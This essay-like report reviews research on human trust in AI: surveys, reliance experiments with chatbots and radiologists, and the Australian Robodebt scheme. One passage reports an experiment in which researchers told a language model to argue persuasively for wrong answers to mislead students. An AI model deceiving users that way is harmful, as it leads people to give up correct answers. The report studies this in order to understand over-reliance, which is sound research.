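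The popularity of a mechanism is also a poor guide to its value. An opt-out gives people control over their data but does not make the system more accurate. Independent assurance had the least support, yet an independent auditor can discover that the bank's human oversight is a formality. The University of Queensland (2021), announcing the team's earlier Australian research, quoted a recommendation for "mechanisms that reassure the community", such as ethical review boards. People are better off without that reassurance if the board has no power to stop a harmful system.

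KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the survey, including through a research partnership that, as Lockey and Gillespie disclosed, also funds Lockey's post. KPMG executives, including its global head of AI, belonged to the advisory group that gave the researchers feedback. Gillespie and colleagues say the research was independent, and the published results give no sign that KPMG influenced the numbers, many of which are unflattering to companies that have adopted AI. The funding is more a reason to examine the choice of questions than to doubt the results. KPMG sells assurance, so it benefits from a finding that assurance would make people more trusting. Researchers would have to test AI systems with and without assurance to find out whether it also makes them fail less often.

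## What experiments and the Robodebt case show about misplaced trust

Unlike the surveys, experiments can show when people rely on an AI system too much or too little, because the experimenters know which of its answers are wrong. They measure over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people follow, and under-reliance as the share of right advice that people reject. In a common design, participants answer a question alone, see the system's advice and answer again.

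Some researchers instead measure how far people move toward the advice. If someone guesses that a jar holds 400 beans, hears 800 from the system and settles on 700, she has moved three quarters of the way. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that such measures describe how much people rely on AI, and that it is harder to measure whether their reliance is appropriate. Moving three quarters of the way is wise if the jar holds 750 beans but a mistake if it holds 450.

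Suppose that a system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Three users respond differently:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana accepts exactly the right answers** | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% |
| **Ben accepts 90 answers, including all the wrong ones** | 80 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 11% |
| **Carla accepts everything** | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0% |

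Ana and Ben both accept 90% of the system's answers, which matches its accuracy, but Ben accepts every error and rejects ten good answers. Carla accepts a larger share than the system's accuracy seems to justify and still does better than Ben. People who cannot tell a system's good answers from its bad ones often do best by accepting every answer, if the system is more accurate than they are.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguished calibration from resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Ben's reliance is calibrated on average, but it has no useful resolution. Gillespie and her colleagues want trust to fit the task, which requires both.

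Experiments also have limits. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 publications and found no field studies. Most experiments observe reliance, which is only indirect evidence of trust. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe people who say they trust an AI system but do not use it, and others who call it untrustworthy but follow its advice.

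### Whether people learn which advice to follow

When Lockey and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021, the evidence was mixed. Some researchers had proposed using explanations to remedy over-trust, while others warned that explanations could cause it, particularly when a system gave a plausible reason for a wrong result. In one experiment, teams playing a street game often ignored automated advice that was entirely accurate, despite being told they needed it to progress. In another, people followed instructions from a system they considered untrustworthy. Most of this work predates chatbots, which can generate arguments for their answers.

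Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn how far to trust a chatbot. In the third of their four experiments, 420 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, and about half of them then discussed five of the questions with a language model. (The others saw only a one-line hint.) The researchers told the model to argue for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, or for the wrong one in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with great confidence. These are the shares of students who gave up the correct answer:

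| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| **Students learned the correct answer after each conversation** | 67% | 21% |
| **Students received no feedback** | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students became much better at resisting an assistant that had misled them. Without feedback they did not clearly improve, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The instructions had already told them that the assistant might be wrong and to think critically, so a general warning was not enough.

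The 67% figure is awkward for advocates of calibrated trust. These students had good reason to trust an assistant that had been right four times out of four, and that trust made them more likely to accept its first error. They had calibrated their trust to its record, but they lacked the resolution to spot a bad answer.

An earlier experiment in the series, with 128 students and no feedback, illustrates why questionnaires can mislead. On a final question that they had been unsure about, an assistant that had always been right persuaded 90% of students, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 89%. But when Jones and colleagues asked how often the assistant had been wrong, students gave the misleading one a higher score (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Their questionnaire answers partly reflected the assistant's accuracy even though their behavior did not.

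Jones and colleagues instructed the model to deceive people and chose questions that most people find difficult, so their percentages do not measure how often chatbots mislead users in daily life. The finding about feedback is more likely to generalize. In *The Confidence Equation*, a paper in the Journal of Management Studies, participants doing corporate credit-rating tasks relied more on the AI after seeing how accurate they and the AI had been, and their accuracy rose. They still favored their own first estimates, although those who moved further toward the AI's estimates made smaller errors. Many employees told Gillespie's team that they use AI output without checking it, which means they do not get this kind of feedback.

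Under-reliance also occurs outside the laboratory. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study, found that students using ChatGPT for quiz problems ignored correct suggestions and answered wrongly in 14.6% of cases, and followed incorrect suggestions in only about 4%. Both figures are shares of all cases, so the second may be low because ChatGPT was seldom wrong and students had few chances to over-rely on it.

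### Explanations, warnings and training

Explanations can make people's decisions more accurate without making them better at judging the advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and scans. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis. The ranked list did not significantly improve accuracy. When its first diagnosis and the accompanying explanation were both wrong,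 radiologists followed the diagnosis 80% of the time.

Spitzer and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find the model's errors. But when the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice about as often with the reasoning (30.4%) as with the diagnosis alone (30.6%). GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases against 75%. The advantage of reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it disappeared in the subset of cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from radiologists judging the advice better and how much from GPT-4 giving better advice.

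Links to sources seem more useful than explanations for telling good answers from bad. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

Warnings often reduce useful reliance as well as over-reliance. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, before and after advice from GPT-4o. Some participants saw a disclaimer urging them to verify the advice, some saw highlighting on words with high model uncertainty, and some received guidance that did not state the answer directly. These measures reduced over-reliance, but in most cases they also reduced useful reliance. Only the disclaimer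 improved people's overall ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice, and only on the logic questions.

A short lesson can have the same drawback. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian high school students math puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half the time. Some of the students first spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works and fails. They followed 49% of the wrong advice, compared with 56% in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they rejected 37% of the right advice, compared with 19% in the control group, a fairly large effect (d = 0.78). The text seems to have made them more suspicious of ChatGPT but no better at telling right advice from wrong, although the sample was very small.

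Longer training that includes practice looks more promising. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French middle-school students, some of whom had attended a two-hour workshop on predicting, checking and improving a chatbot's answers. Two days later, the workshop students judged more accurately whether answers were correct. After using a prompt that left out important information, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual students, and 27 workshop participants missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also did not test whether the improvement lasted.

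Bad AI advice can still mislead doctors who have had 20 hours of training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed such training diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those who received error-free advice. Some of that gap may reflect the loss of good advice in those three cases, because the trial had no group working without AI. It also had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

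This evidence complicates Gillespie and her colleagues' recommendation of AI literacy. Telling people that AI makes mistakes may only shift them from relying on it too much toward relying on it too little. They are more likely to become discerning if they practice judging answers they can check and then find out whether they were right.

### Robodebt

In these experiments, people could reject the system's advice. Australian welfare recipients had much less choice under the scheme known as Robodebt, because a government agency relied on an automated system and the recipients bore the consequences. Gillespie co-authored a study of the scheme, *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2022). A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023.

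The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to find people who had earned more than they declared while receiving benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures. When recipients did not provide payslips or other evidence, the system could divide their annual income by 26 and treat the result as their income for every fortnight. This method is accurate only for people whose income stays the same all year.

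Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing in the other half, when she correctly claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The system averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, that income would entitle her to only A$100. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

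Anyone with a calculator could have found this error. But the agency had removed much of the checking its staff used to do, and it expected recipients to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. A recipient could have good reasons to distrust the system and still have to pay. Well-calibrated trust did not protect her unless she could also contest the decision. This is why the inclusion of contestability and human oversight in Gillespie and her colleagues' 2020 guide matters.

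The government received several warnings. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way was unlawful. In 2017 a tribunal began to overturn debts based on it, but the agency neither appealed those early decisions nor abandoned the method. In 2019 the government conceded in court that such a debt was unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Unlike the students who learned from feedback, the agency kept using its method despite evidence of its errors.

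Officials who believed that averaging revealed real debts trusted the system too much. Those who knew about the legal advice and continued anyway failed in a different way, by relying on a system they had reason to think was unlawful. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues used ideas about complex systems and the limits of organizations, not misplaced trust alone, to explain how the scheme began, continued and lost legitimacy. They urged governments to establish robust governance of automated decisions. The Royal Commission similarly recommended independent scrutiny of the algorithms behind such decisions and a clear way for people to challenge them.

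Robodebt shows that institutions can over-trust even systems simple enough to understand. This one case doesn't show how often they do so, since researchers studied it because it had gone badly wrong. Nor does it prove that better governance would have prevented the harm. Independent auditors would probably have found the error quickly, but officials who ignored their own lawyers might have ignored auditors too.

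### Why no single level of trust in AI is right

Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic, while the radiologists used a language model that could interpret scans. A person could sensibly distrust Robodebt and give the language model some weight. Everett and colleagues argue more generally that trust in AI "is not one thing", because it varies with the system, the person and the context.

Even leading chatbots differ greatly in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. In tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in October and November 2026, individual models guessed on between 4% and 59% of the questions they could not answer correctly.

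These rates leave out the questions that each model answered correctly, so they are not overall error rates. For example, one model might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and give wrong answers to 60% of the rest. It would give 92 answers, of which 12 (13%) are wrong. Another might answer only 50 correctly but give wrong answers to just 4% of the rest. It would give 52 answers, of which two (4%) are wrong. Each answer from the second model deserves more trust, even though the first answers more questions correctly.

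The right level of trust can also vary within one model, so no single level is right for "AI" in general. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4's top diagnosis was right in 65% of cases when it produced a ranked list and in 80% when it reasoned step by step.

### When miscalibrated trust might be useful

Collins and Juvina (2021) argue in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* that calibrating trust too tightly can be a mistake. Judging trustworthiness takes effort, and people who withdraw trust after every disappointment may never discover that the other party has improved. Two players who keep betraying each other in a repeated game have no reason to trust each other, but they can escape the deadlock if one risks cooperating.

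To test their theory, Collins and Juvina had 44 people play 120 rounds of an investment game with three computer-controlled partners. In each round, participants could keep 40 points or send some to the partners, who at first returned three times what they received. One partner was always available, and the others accepted points only every three or six rounds on average. Participants sent less to the rarely available partners, although all three were equally generous. After round 70, all the partners returned only about as much as they received. Participants then sent less to the always-available partner and, for a while, more to the other two. Collins and Juvina interpreted the initial reluctance to send points to the rarely available partners as under-trust, and the later increase as temporary over-trust that helps people build new relationships.

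Neither pattern clearly shows miscalibration. Points sent to an absent partner came back without a profit, so it made sense to favor the partner who was always there. When that partner became less generous, the other two had most recently returned triple, so moving points to them was reasonable. The experiment also didn't show that over-trust is beneficial, because the partners never rewarded it. The researchers excluded 11 of the 44 participants, in part because their behavior looked erratic.

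The argument about deadlock is stronger, but it depends on a partner who responds to being trusted. A colleague may work harder because someone gave her a second chance, but a user's trust does not make a chatbot more accurate. The company behind the chatbot may still improve it, and people who gave up on chatbots years ago will not notice unless they try one again. They can do so without over-trusting it if they ask questions they can already answer.
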